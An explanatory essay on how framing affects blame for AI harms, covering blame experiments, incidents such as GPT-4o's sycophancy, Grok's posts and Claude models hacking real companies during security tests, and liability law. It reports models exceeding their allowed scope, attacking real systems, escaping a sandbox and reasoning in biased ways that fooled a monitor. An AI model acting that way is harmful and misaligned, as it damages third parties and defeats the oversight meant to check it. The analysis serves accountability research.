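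This is an opinion article, and Killoran and Park don't test whether the kind of complaint people make matches the fault that investigators later find. The juror who gave the AI 65% complained that it deleted data "without checking with anyone first". That accurately describes a missing safeguard, much like the missing confirmation step at Railway that helped to destroy PocketOS's database. Including such a step is a design choice, and the deployer could have made it differently. Yet the juror put no separate blame on the deployer, because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion".

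### Crime as a beast

None of these experiments included a monster, but research on crime has tested a creature metaphor. In 2011 Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky had people read a short report on crime in a fictional city. One version described crime as a beast preying on the city and the other as a virus infecting it, with the same statistics in both. Readers of the beast version were more inclined to suggest police and prisons, and less inclined to suggest social reform, than readers of the virus version.

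The result became famous, but when Gerard Steen and colleagues repeated the test in 2014, adding a version with no metaphor, they found that the metaphors made no difference. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion about crime policy had shifted since their first experiments. They updated their measures and found the effect again. A single metaphor can probably influence people's choice of policy, but the effect seems small and easy to lose with a different questionnaire.

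The beast experiments measured which remedy people preferred, not whom they blamed. They still suggest how monster images could matter for AI. People hunt or cage a dangerous beast, so those who picture an AI system as a creature might want it shut down or locked up, and think less about who should compensate the victims. They might equally demand both containment and compensation.

### The missing experiment

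The experiments support a narrower claim than the critics make. Giving an AI a name, a personality or the role of an independent agent tends to bring it more blame. The evidence that this reduces the company's blame is weak. It comes from a disputable regression, an answer sheet on which blaming one party more meant blaming another less, and a correlation across participants. Epstein and colleagues found that the maker's share of the blame rose. Hou and colleagues detected no effect from removing humanlike words from background articles. No participants in these studies read a creature image, so the results don't rule out an effect from such images.

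A direct test would give five groups of readers different versions of a news report, about 400 words long, on an accident like the one at PocketOS. Every version would name the developer and the deployer and mention one decision by each, such as a short testing period and a password that gave too much access. The first group would read about a "software agent". The second would read the same facts with the agent described as a demon that someone had summoned, and the third with it described as Frankenstein's monster. The fourth would get the monster version with an added sentence about Victor, who made the monster and ran away. The fifth would read about a runaway train, to check whether any effect comes from the creature or from a vivid and alarming comparison of any kind. Using several reports on different accidents would keep the result from depending on one text.

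The main outcome should be how participants divide liability for a $100,000 loss among the developer, the deployer and the customer, with no option to charge the AI. Participants would also rate everyone's blame on separate scales, which would show whether a party's share changed because participants blamed that party more or less, or only because the shares must add up to a fixed total. Half of each group would have the chance to blame the AI before dividing the loss and half would not, a comparison that Nguyen and colleagues lacked. At the end, the researchers would ask participants whether Frankenstein is the monster or the scientist.

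The experiment would have to be large. Researchers need about 390 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, and nearly 1,600 in each to detect a tenth. With groups of about 60, Petersen and Almor could reliably detect only differences of at least half a standard deviation, or some 12 points on their scale for the company.

The critics would expect all the creature groups to make the companies pay less than the "software agent" group does. Readers of Shelley would expect the group told about Victor to make the developer pay more, and perhaps also people who already knew who Frankenstein was. If the payments barely differed, the critics could still argue that the effect builds up over years of headlines, but showing that would require a different kind of study.

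## What was decided and what was unforeseen in recent AI incidents

The experiments on blame used invented accidents, in which the researchers fixed the facts and varied the wording. After a real accident, people also argue about the facts, especially how much of the harm resulted from somebody's decision. Four incidents from 2025 and 2026 are documented well enough to attempt to judge that, though the records are uneven. Much of the information comes from the companies themselves, so their admissions are more credible than their excuses.

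### Flattery in ChatGPT

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to flatter its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the chatbot validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Sycophancy is the field's usual word for such eager agreement.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score answers by different standards, such as correctness or safety. Staff decide how much each signal counts. For this update, they added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This and several other changes had each looked useful alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

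Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 5 and 9. If the user ratings make up a tenth of the total, the frank answer scores higher, at 7.7 to 6.3. If they make up four tenths, the flattering answer scores higher, at 7.2 to 6.8. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, much as the points led the boat to circle, although nobody has changed the main signal or asked for flattery, and OpenAI's own guidelines for its models discourage it.

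OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no pre-release test measured it. The automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it, but some expert testers said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update despite their concerns because of the test results and the users' response. A week later it wrote that "this was the wrong call". By then it had changed the system prompt, late on Sunday, April 27, and restored the earlier version of the model over the next day or so.

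The trial with users was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new signal, namely whether people were pleased. Nobody intended the flattery, but OpenAI could have foreseen it, and some of its testers had partly noticed it.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described "unintended side effects" of desirable qualities. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) criticized it as "relatively thin". He compared the company's later, longer statement to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was "an AI personality bug". Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had "trained and deployed" a model whose goals plainly differed from the ones OpenAI meant it to have. Critics of anthropomorphic language would object to the word "goals". Yet Adler's sentence is also the harshest on OpenAI,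 because it explicitly names the company as the one that trained and deployed the model.

### The instructions behind "MechaHitler"

On July 8, 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies on X, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* notes that Elon Musk had promoted an update a few days earlier, saying it would "significantly" improve Grok's responses.

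xAI traced the posts to a different change, which had gone live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before. It brought back old instructions that the company had retired. To find the harmful lines, xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove one piece at a time and compare the results. Willison (2025) reproduces what it found. One line told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply "just like a human". A chatbot that matches the tone of whoever it answers will sound extreme when it answers extremists, and xAI conceded that the old code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts".

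None of those lines mentions Jews or Hitler, so nobody explicitly told Grok to write the posts. But anyone who had read the angrier parts of X could have guessed that the instructions might lead to them. xAI had also learned in February, when an altered prompt made Grok hold back answers about Musk and Trump, that a few words could change what the chatbot said in public. It published the results of its experiments within four days of the posts. It could have run similar experiments on the instructions beforehand, although the fault was easier to find after the posts had appeared.

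In the passage that The Post Millennial quotes, xAI says that an update "was implemented" and "caused the @grok system to deviate from its intended behavior". The explanation does not describe Grok as a creature, and it does not mention whoever at xAI implemented the update. Nissenbaum called this barrier to accountability "bugs", and advice against humanlike verbs would not remove it.

xAI also said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". That is at best half true. The instructions came from outside the model, but the model turned a few lines about tone and candor into praise for Hitler, and another model might well have done something milder with them.

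### Two apologies from one account

xAI published its July apology on Grok's own X account. The Indian trade publication afaqs! (2025) duly reported that the chatbot "has apologised". Maginative pointed out that the posts seemed to be an official statement from xAI and not generated text.

Six months later journalists made the opposite mistake. Reuters, CNBC and Newsweek treated Grok's prompted apology for its sexualized images as real news. Techdirt, Ball and Parker Molloy were right to object, but the mistake is easier to understand because reporters had seen xAI use the account for its own statements in July. A company that publishes its press releases and its chatbot's output under one name can expect people to confuse them, even if it doesn't want them to.

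The images involved less unforeseen behavior than any of the other incidents, because users asked for them and Grok supplied them. xAI had connected an image tool to a social network, and someone must have decided which requests it would refuse and how much testing was enough. The details of those decisions are still unclear, though the lawsuits against xAI may reveal more.

### Claude on the open internet

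Anthropic tests its models' hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice machine and find hidden information. The models run without the usual safeguards because the tests are meant to measure what they can do. In four such exercises, all built by the testing company Irregular, Claude models got into the systems of real organizations. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

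Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with the same name as its fictional target, recognized in its written reasoning that the company was real, and attacked it anyway as part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode from various points, so it may have stopped by luck. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's systems. Anthropic did not find the remaining case, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, until August.

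Anthropic explained these events three times in about six weeks, each time putting more weight on the models' conduct. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) mainly blamed the test, calling the events "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The prompts had led the models to believe, "arguably reasonably", that everything they encountered was a simulation. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed a security failure, but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

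In September, Anthropic withdrew its first interpretation, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, and admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

The new reading rests partly on resampling, in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from a point in the original record after altering the evidence. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed separate copies of the model individual results from the incident without the preceding history, and these copies were much more likely to take the results as signs of a real system. So the model's repeated statement that everything was a simulation can't have been just an honest reading of the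 evidence. Anthropic calls it biased reasoning, and reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

The same statements misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors, which is itself a language model. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning, and about 50% when researchers showed it only the actions and results. Reporters had made a similar mistake with Grok's apology, and headline writers with the "confession" of the agent that deleted PocketOS's database. A system's account of its own conduct is also generated output, so somebody has to check it against the logs.

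### More than a misconfiguration

The open connection was an accident, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about it until the review in July. But several decisions made its consequences worse. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, rather than instructing them not to use it, and set no limits on where they could look. Anthropic concedes that it relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration, and that it could have checked the connection and watched the tests as they ran.

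Anthropic also chose between two versions of Mythos 5 that it had trained differently. Training for one included exercises meant to teach the model where to stop, for example by making a task impossible and rewarding the model for accepting failure. Staff worried that these exercises made the model lazy. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now calls removing the exercises a mistake.

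OpenAI had made a similar choice with GPT-4o when, despite a faint warning, it released the version that people liked. Neither warning would have alarmed many managers at the time. That is a fair excuse for missing such a warning once, but a weaker one for a company that has since read the other's report.

It is hard to say how much the training choice mattered. Anthropic later compared the released model with a sister version trained on more of these exercises, and scored both for biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. The released model averaged 4.1 and the sister version 2.8. But the sister version had a broader set of exercises than the one Anthropic had passed over, so the comparison can't show what effect that set would have had.

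Anthropic had described milder forms of both faults in earlier system cards, but its tests before release did not show that they could be this severe. It has since built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, in which Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 33% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and 12% for a smaller model, Sonnet 5. The situation can't fully explain the behavior, since the models differed so much in the same situation. The exact rates are less informative, because an AI auditor was trying to draw out bad behavior and because the models that called their surroundings fake were correct this time.

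An incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, supports the same conclusion. In this case, the testers had provided internet access on purpose, and Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during the test.

### "Breakout" at Google and Meta

Irregular tested models for other developers too. On August 5, 2026, Meta disclosed that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company's systems during a test. In September Google confirmed that Gemini models had entered three companies' systems in May.

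Many headlines described an escape. The Straits Times ran a Reuters story under the headline *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Moon's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (2026) used the same image, although its summary attributes the incident to a misconfiguration by the testing partner. Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* began by adding Meta to the list of companies "with AI agents going rogue", then quoted Meta's statement that Irregular had inadvertently given the model internet access. *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*, an Associated Press story published by WDBO, described the model as getting onto the internet "on its own".

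In July, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment and went on to reach the AI platform Hugging Face. The Claude models had no such barrier to overcome because they found an open connection, and Meta's account and the reports on Gemini describe the same fault. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular insisted that there had been no "sandbox escape", a sandbox being a sealed test environment. Irregular's own report, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, states that internet access was "unintentionally made available". The headline of CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* still used the term. Readers of such headlines can't tell whether a model defeated its containment or had none, and the two problems need different repairs.

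The companies' word, "misconfiguration", is accurate, but it explains only how the models reached the internet, not why they attacked what they found there. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, did address the reason. She said that Gemini had thought the websites were within the scope of its test, and that it stopped when it realized they belonged to real companies. She added that the events showed the importance of training models "to act responsibly". Logs can confirm that Gemini stopped, but her statement about what it thought is the sort of claim that Anthropic made about Claude in July and took back in September.

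The phrase "a misconfiguration by Irregular" also moves the blame to a contractor. The Next Web (2026) remarked that Meta's phrasing spread the responsibility around. This is plainly displacement of responsibility, done without a monster metaphor. Anthropic was more generous in July, writing that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

Not every journalist described the incident as an escape. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, wrote that "the details point to human error on this one". The full headline of TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) adds that Google "kept it quiet for months". "For months" may be a little unfair, since Irregular says it notified the developers in late July, about seven weeks before the story came out, but the headline does identify something for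 which Google is responsible. TechSpot's article on Claude blamed the models, saying they "went rogue", and mocked as corporate jargon the phrase "failure of operational security", with which Anthropic had blamed itself.

A letter to Meta from the Office of US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) states that Muse Spark 1.1 "autonomously hacked" another organization, which strongly frames the model as an agent. The letter also questions Meta's safeguards, its containment and monitoring, and how the company authorizes tests with reduced guardrails. Calling the model autonomous didn't lead the senator's office to overlook its developer. One letter from a legislator proves little about ordinary readers, but the critics' argument is partly about law and policy, and the letter is evidence against that part.

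### Sorting the cases

| | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Grok, July 2025 | Grok, January 2026 | Claude, disclosed July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the system did | Flattered users, fueled anger, urged impulsive acts | Posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler | Made sexualized images of real people, including children | Entered real organizations' systems during hacking tests |
| Human decisions | Added a signal from users' thumbs; released the update despite testers' doubts | Made a change that restored retired instructions | Connected an image tool to X; choices about filters unclear | Set no limits in the prompts; relied on one layer of defense; released the more usable version |
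| What nobody intended | The flattery | The step from lines about tone to praise for Hitler | Little, since users asked for the images | The open connection; attacks despite signs that the targets were real |
| Who knew beforehand | Staff knew the risk; some testers sensed a problem | xAI knew that prompt changes could alter Grok's answers | Unclear | Nobody knew of the open connection; Anthropic knew milder forms of the behavior |
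| Company's wording | "Side effects", then "the wrong call" | An update "was implemented" | "Legacy media lies" | An operational failure, then misalignment |
| Wording in the press | OpenAI "trained and deployed" it | Grok, or the Grok team, apologized | Grok apologized | Models "went rogue" |

Every column contains at least one decision that people could have made differently, so none of the four cases fits the creature view alone. The share of unforeseen behavior ranges from almost none in the image case to a lot in the Claude case.

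The sexualized images fit the displacement view best. The harm depended on what the company allowed, and the headlines named the chatbot when they should have named the company. Grok's antisemitic posts fit only half of that view. Decisions explain most of what happened, but it was the word "update", not a monster metaphor, that hid xAI's staff. Asking who made the update would correct that. In the GPT-4o case, the critics are right about the cause but have little reason to object to the wording, at least after OpenAI's second statement. The flattery was emergent, but it was mild and predictable, and much less strange than the villainous behavior that training on bad code produced in the laboratory.

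Explaining the Claude case takes both views. Anthropic believes that none of the four intrusions would have happened if the connection had been closed. The simulations suggest that a different model would probably have done less harm with the connection open. Someone who blamed only the "misconfiguration" would close the connection, consider the matter settled, and be unprepared for what Mythos 5 did at the AI Security Institute. The defenders' point that the behavior itself needs explaining therefore has practical value. But it doesn't excuse anyone, because the behavior came out of training in which Anthropic had preferred the more usable version.

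Mythos 5 did not behave much like a monster either. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination with other agents and no attempt to hide anything from its overseers. Mythos 5 was more like the genie that Schneier and Raghavan describe, which grants a wish regardless of the consequences, than a demon or a rebellious shoggoth.

After these incidents, Anthropic, Meta and xAI first blamed the setup rather than the model, and the word "rogue" came from journalists. This also counts against the critics' view that creature images shield developers, since developers would then be expected to use such images after an accident. The model is what these companies sell, and a Contractor's mistake harms a developer's reputation less than a reckless product does. Anthropic's September account runs against this interest, which is a reason to believe it. The account is not wholly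 disinterested, because Anthropic also argues for slowing down AI development across the industry, and alarming findings help that case. METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed with Anthropic to investigate the four incidents, with access to transcripts and employees.

### What incident data could add

Four cases are too few to establish a rate, especially when they were chosen because they are well documented. Companies that publish long explanations are overrepresented, and incidents that nobody noticed are missing. When Anthropic contacted two of the organizations its models had entered, neither had detected the activity.

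The public databases cannot yet fill the gap. The OECD's monitor has two entries on Meta's test, both from August 6, with summaries written by AI. According to OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), the model altered another company's internal systems, which counts as harm to property. According to OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026), no damage occurred. A third entry, OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), combines Meta's test with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, so a count of entries would include Meta's intrusion three times.

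The AI Incident Database groups press reports of the same event under one numbered incident. The database's *Claude Mythos 5* lists 16 reports on the malicious package, and its *Muse Spark 1.1* lists three on Meta's test. Researchers studying wording could use these groups to check which reports of an event say "rogue" or "escaped" and which mention a decision by the company.

Developers can use their own logs to count the times nothing went wrong, which the press can't do. In its first review, Anthropic found intrusions in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. The review missed another run, which turned up in August among transcripts outside the original set. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. These figures roughly indicate how often Claude broke into real systems during tests at one company, but not how often incidents in general come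 from bad decisions rather than from behavior nobody expected.

To show what was decided and what was unforeseen, each incident report would have to record who changed what beforehand, whether anyone had warned of the danger, and whether a user had asked for the output. Investigators would also need to rerun the incident with the fault in the setup removed, and again with a different model in the same setup. Outsiders can rarely do this without the developer's help, which is one argument for making incident reports mandatory.

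## Can a company plead that the AI acted on its own?

A company that publicly blames its own product may lose customers, but it could have more to gain by doing so in court. If a judge accepted that an AI system had acted on its own, the injured person might have nobody to collect from. The best-known attempt to argue this was in a dispute over an airline refund of less than C$900.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to its reply, a passenger who had already traveled could still apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. The reply also linked to a page with the real policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back, then applied well within the 90 days. Air Canada refused the refund, although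 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

The Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small claims body in British Columbia, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot", but didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

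Rivers treated the case as negligent misrepresentation, a seller's failure to take reasonable care that what it tells customers is accurate. He saw no reason why Moffatt should have checked one part of the website against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees.

The phrase "separate legal entity" is Rivers's paraphrase, though people often quote it as the airline's own words. Air Canada's actual argument was broader and odder, since it would also have excused the airline for the mistakes of its human staff. The airline sent an employee to argue the case and gave no evidence about how the chatbot worked or who had built it. *Whose Responsibility Is It Anyway* (2024), a legal commentary, suggests that if Air Canada had bought the software from another company, a more serious defense might have been to bring that company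 into the case and ask it to share the cost. The two companies would then have argued over which of them had trained the chatbot badly, and neither would have needed to blame the chatbot.

### What California's law bars

California has since ruled the argument out by statute. Assembly Bill 316, by Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, took effect on January 1, 2026 as Civil Code section 1714.46.

Subdivision (a) defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system, with varying degrees of autonomy, that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can affect physical or virtual surroundings. This definition is very broad. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill, gives examples ranging from search engines and social media algorithms to the most advanced models.

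Subdivision (b) applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI that allegedly caused the harm. Baker Botts, a law firm, reads this as covering the whole supply chain, from the company that trains a model to the business that uses it. It "shall not be a defense" that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", and the defendant "may not assert" that it did. The ban on asserting this could matter a good deal in a jury trial, because it gives a judge grounds to stop a lawyer from even suggesting to jurors that the AI was to blame.

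Subdivision (c) preserves every other defense. Defendants may still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability, or the comparative fault (share of the blame) of "any other person or entity".

If PocketOS had lost its data for good and sued Cursor in California, Cursor could not have defended itself by saying that the agent deleted the database on its own. It could have argued that Railway should have required a confirmation, that somebody had given the access tokens too much power, or that no reasonable company would have expected an agent to delete a customer's live data against its instructions. That last argument is close to the barred one, since "it acted by itself" and "we could not have expected it" may describe the same nine-second deletion. But the permitted argument is about what the company could have expected, so PocketOS could have answered it with Cursor's test results and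 earlier customer complaints, whereas a debate about whether software can act by itself would not have been useful.

### Why legislators wanted it, and who objected

The bill's sponsors mostly wanted to save time. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego told legislators that courts had needed 25 years to apply ordinary product liability law to Amazon's marketplace. The institute did not want families to wait as long for an answer about AI. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) stressed that liability deters carelessness, because a company that expects to pay for it has a reason to spend money on testing.

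TechNet, a network of technology executives, objected that the bill risked imposing strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was careful. The privacy committee's staff replied that the bill did not change the basis for liability. By June 2025 TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had a narrower complaint. They wrote that they understood the bill's aim but feared courts would exclude any evidence about the AI system, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or someone else's fault. This was a reasonable worry about a one-sentence rule, and Senate amendments largely addressed it by stating what defendants could still argue.

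The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), the staff analysis for the final vote, does not fully reflect the change. It repeats a sentence from the spring saying that defendants might argue that an AI "acted unforeseeably, a contention this bill seeks to foreclose". Under subdivision (c), however, defendants can still offer evidence that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

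The same analysis has an example that shows how little the law changes. A fictional company, XYZ Corp., sells navigation software for self-driving cars. To save money, it skips testing how the software handles construction zones. The software accelerates at an unmarked road closure, and the car hits a pedestrian. The pedestrian still has to prove that XYZ owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. XYZ can still argue that the car's manufacturer should have fitted a manual override, but it can't argue that the software decided to accelerate.

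Another industry group, Chamber of Progress, complained that the bill put "the cart before the horse", because legislators were ruling out defenses before anyone had settled when plaintiffs may sue. That description is fair, but the privacy committee's staff pointed out that the opponents never explained what good would come of letting a defendant blame the tool.

### Had any developer tried it?

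Lawyers and legislators disagree about whether anyone has ever used this defense. Baker Botts writes that AB 316 eliminates a defense that "some AI developers have attempted to assert". According to the California Assembly's analysis, the defense "has not been legally tested".

The only attempt that Baker Botts names is Air Canada's. Air Canada was a deployer, nothing in the decision suggests that it had developed the chatbot, and the case went before a Canadian small claims tribunal. The committees in Sacramento found no other example either. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called autonomy a "theoretical defense that does not appear to have been used in California" and thought it unlikely to succeed. The Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with it and, like Baker Botts, cited Air Canada as the one attempt. (It relied on a BBC article that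 put Rivers's paraphrase in the airline's mouth.)

So the legislators' account is better, although it is also flawed. In the XYZ example, staff wrote that courts weigh the autonomy defense case by case, but they cited no court that had done so, and a page later they called the defense untested. A developer may have tried it in a case that settled before any judge wrote about it. The public evidence, though, is one deployer's vague argument, which a tribunal member read as a claim about autonomy and rejected in a paragraph. Baker Botts itself calls the defense "always legally questionable".

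If that is right, AB 316 probably changes few outcomes. The Senate's appropriations staff expected that removing a defense might help plaintiffs win and lead to more lawsuits. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which supported the bill, was probably more accurate when it told senators that the bill would not make any plaintiff's case easier to prove.

### What AI companies plead instead

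The defenses AI companies do use are clearest in lawsuits over chatbots and suicide. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in federal court in Florida after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. He had grown attached to a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to go ahead.

The company had argued that the First Amendment protects chatbot output because users have a right to receive speech. This argument doesn't require the company to say who is speaking. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that Conway rejected it. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes a less final ruling, in which Conway held that the company could rely on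 its users' rights, but she was not prepared to hold that the output was protected speech. The company could therefore raise the argument again.

Character Technologies also argued that its chatbot was a service and not a product. A company that wins this point escapes claims of strict product liability, which applies to defective products and doesn't require proof of carelessness. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about specific design features. Courts have split on the same question about social media. In 2023 a California judge found Facebook "more akin to a service", while a federal judge in the same state assessed the platforms' functions one by one. Rinkerman (2026), in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, notes that rulings at this stage decide only whether a complaint can proceed, not whether its allegations are true.

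Another defense is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from lawsuits over content that other people post. The California Assembly's analysis lists it among the defenses that companies have raised against claims of harm from AI. Section 230 suits a chatbot less well than a social network, because the company's own model writes the reply. A developer that stressed how independently its model writes might weaken this defense, since it would be harder to present the text as somebody else's post.

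In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the company's defense focused on the user's conduct. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges strict product liability and negligence, both for defective design and for failure to warn. Claims Journal (2025) reports that OpenAI, in its November answer, denied that ChatGPT caused the death and said that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown risk factors for years before using it. *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* quotes the filing's argument that, if anything could count as a cause, it was Raine's own "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT".

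In that list, OpenAI applies the word "unforeseeable" to what the boy did, not to the model. The filing does present the chatbot as acting when it directed him to seek help, which reflects well on the company. OpenAI thus shifts responsibility onto a user who has died, through usage rules that the company wrote. Maitra and colleagues had criticized disclaimers for working in much the same way.

Outside court, OpenAI has come closer to saying that its model did something nobody intended. In a statement to the New York Times, quoted by Semafor, the company said that safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". This would be a risky defense. It suggests that the failure was unintended, but also that OpenAI knows about it, and the Raines' lawyers would ask when the company found out.

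### The cases up to December 2026

On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court combined twelve lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raines', into one proceeding. His order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), also paused all twelve until a trial judge took over. OpenAI supported the combination, and the Raines opposed it. In its filings there, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service", repeating Character.AI's argument.

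The plaintiffs who asked for coordination blame design choices: ChatGPT's memory for intimate details, its flattery, its constant availability and its "anthropomorphic mannerisms". Critics of anthropomorphic language fear that a humanlike machine will draw blame away from its maker, but these plaintiffs treat the humanlike manner as a defect that OpenAI built.

Other cases follow the same pattern. A woman sued OpenAI in federal court in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to throw out a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions.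 The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI's argument there was about a parallel case in state court, so the ruling gives little indication of whether its other defenses would succeed.

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. On October 16 Tech Justice Law, a legal advocacy group, announced three more suits in San Francisco, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. No court seems to have published a ruling yet on OpenAI's main defenses in the combined cases, and settlements may prevent some rulings. In January 2026, for example, a Colorado family and Character Technologies agreed in principle to settle the family's case.

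### A defense that needs no creature

A company could still claim in court that nobody designed the behavior. In many design defect cases, the plaintiff has to show that a safer design was feasible. The National Law Review suggests that language models may not fit this test, because no specific piece of programming produces a given reply. It quotes Amodei, who wrote in 2025 that developers cannot say precisely why a generative system chooses the words it does. A defendant could therefore argue that no alternative design would have prevented the harmful reply.

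AB 316 probably does not stop a company from making this argument, because the argument concerns causation and doesn't depend on the AI having acted on its own. The plaintiffs can best respond by focusing on choices that engineers did make. Nobody wrote the sentence that ChatGPT produced on a given night, but people at OpenAI decided to have it remember earlier conversations, and they could have designed it to end some conversations. Jurors may be receptive to such claims. Tech Justice Law's *Monthly Tech Law Breakdowns* records "historic verdicts" against Meta and Google in March 2026 over the design of their platforms.

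### Jurors and lawmakers

These cases weaken one version of the displacement view. If creature images gave companies a useful legal excuse, their lawyers should be using it, but they argue about speech, services and misuse instead. A company that told a judge its product had a will of its own would be admitting that it sold something it couldn't control, and the law is already strict with people who keep dangerous animals.

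The people who describe the chatbot as an agent are often the ones suing its maker. The Raines, who sued OpenAI, say that ChatGPT systematically isolated their son from his family. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents in another suit against the company accuse the chatbot of effectively practicing medicine without a license. Describing the product as an agent can make it sound more dangerous, and plaintiffs can still blame its maker.

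Jurors are a more serious worry. AB 316 limits what a defendant may assert, but it can't control what jurors think, and more than a third of the mock jurors in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment gave the AI some of the fault. Subdivision (c) mentions only the fault of a "person or entity", so a California jury presumably has to assign the AI's share to someone else. In the experiment, some of it went to the victim or the user. OpenAI's defense in *Raine* gives jurors a reason to blame the user too. Nobody has tested the combination, but a juror who already blames the AI, and then hears for days about the user's misuse, could end up shifting the AI's share of the fault to the user at the family's expense, even if no lawyer calls the AI a monster.

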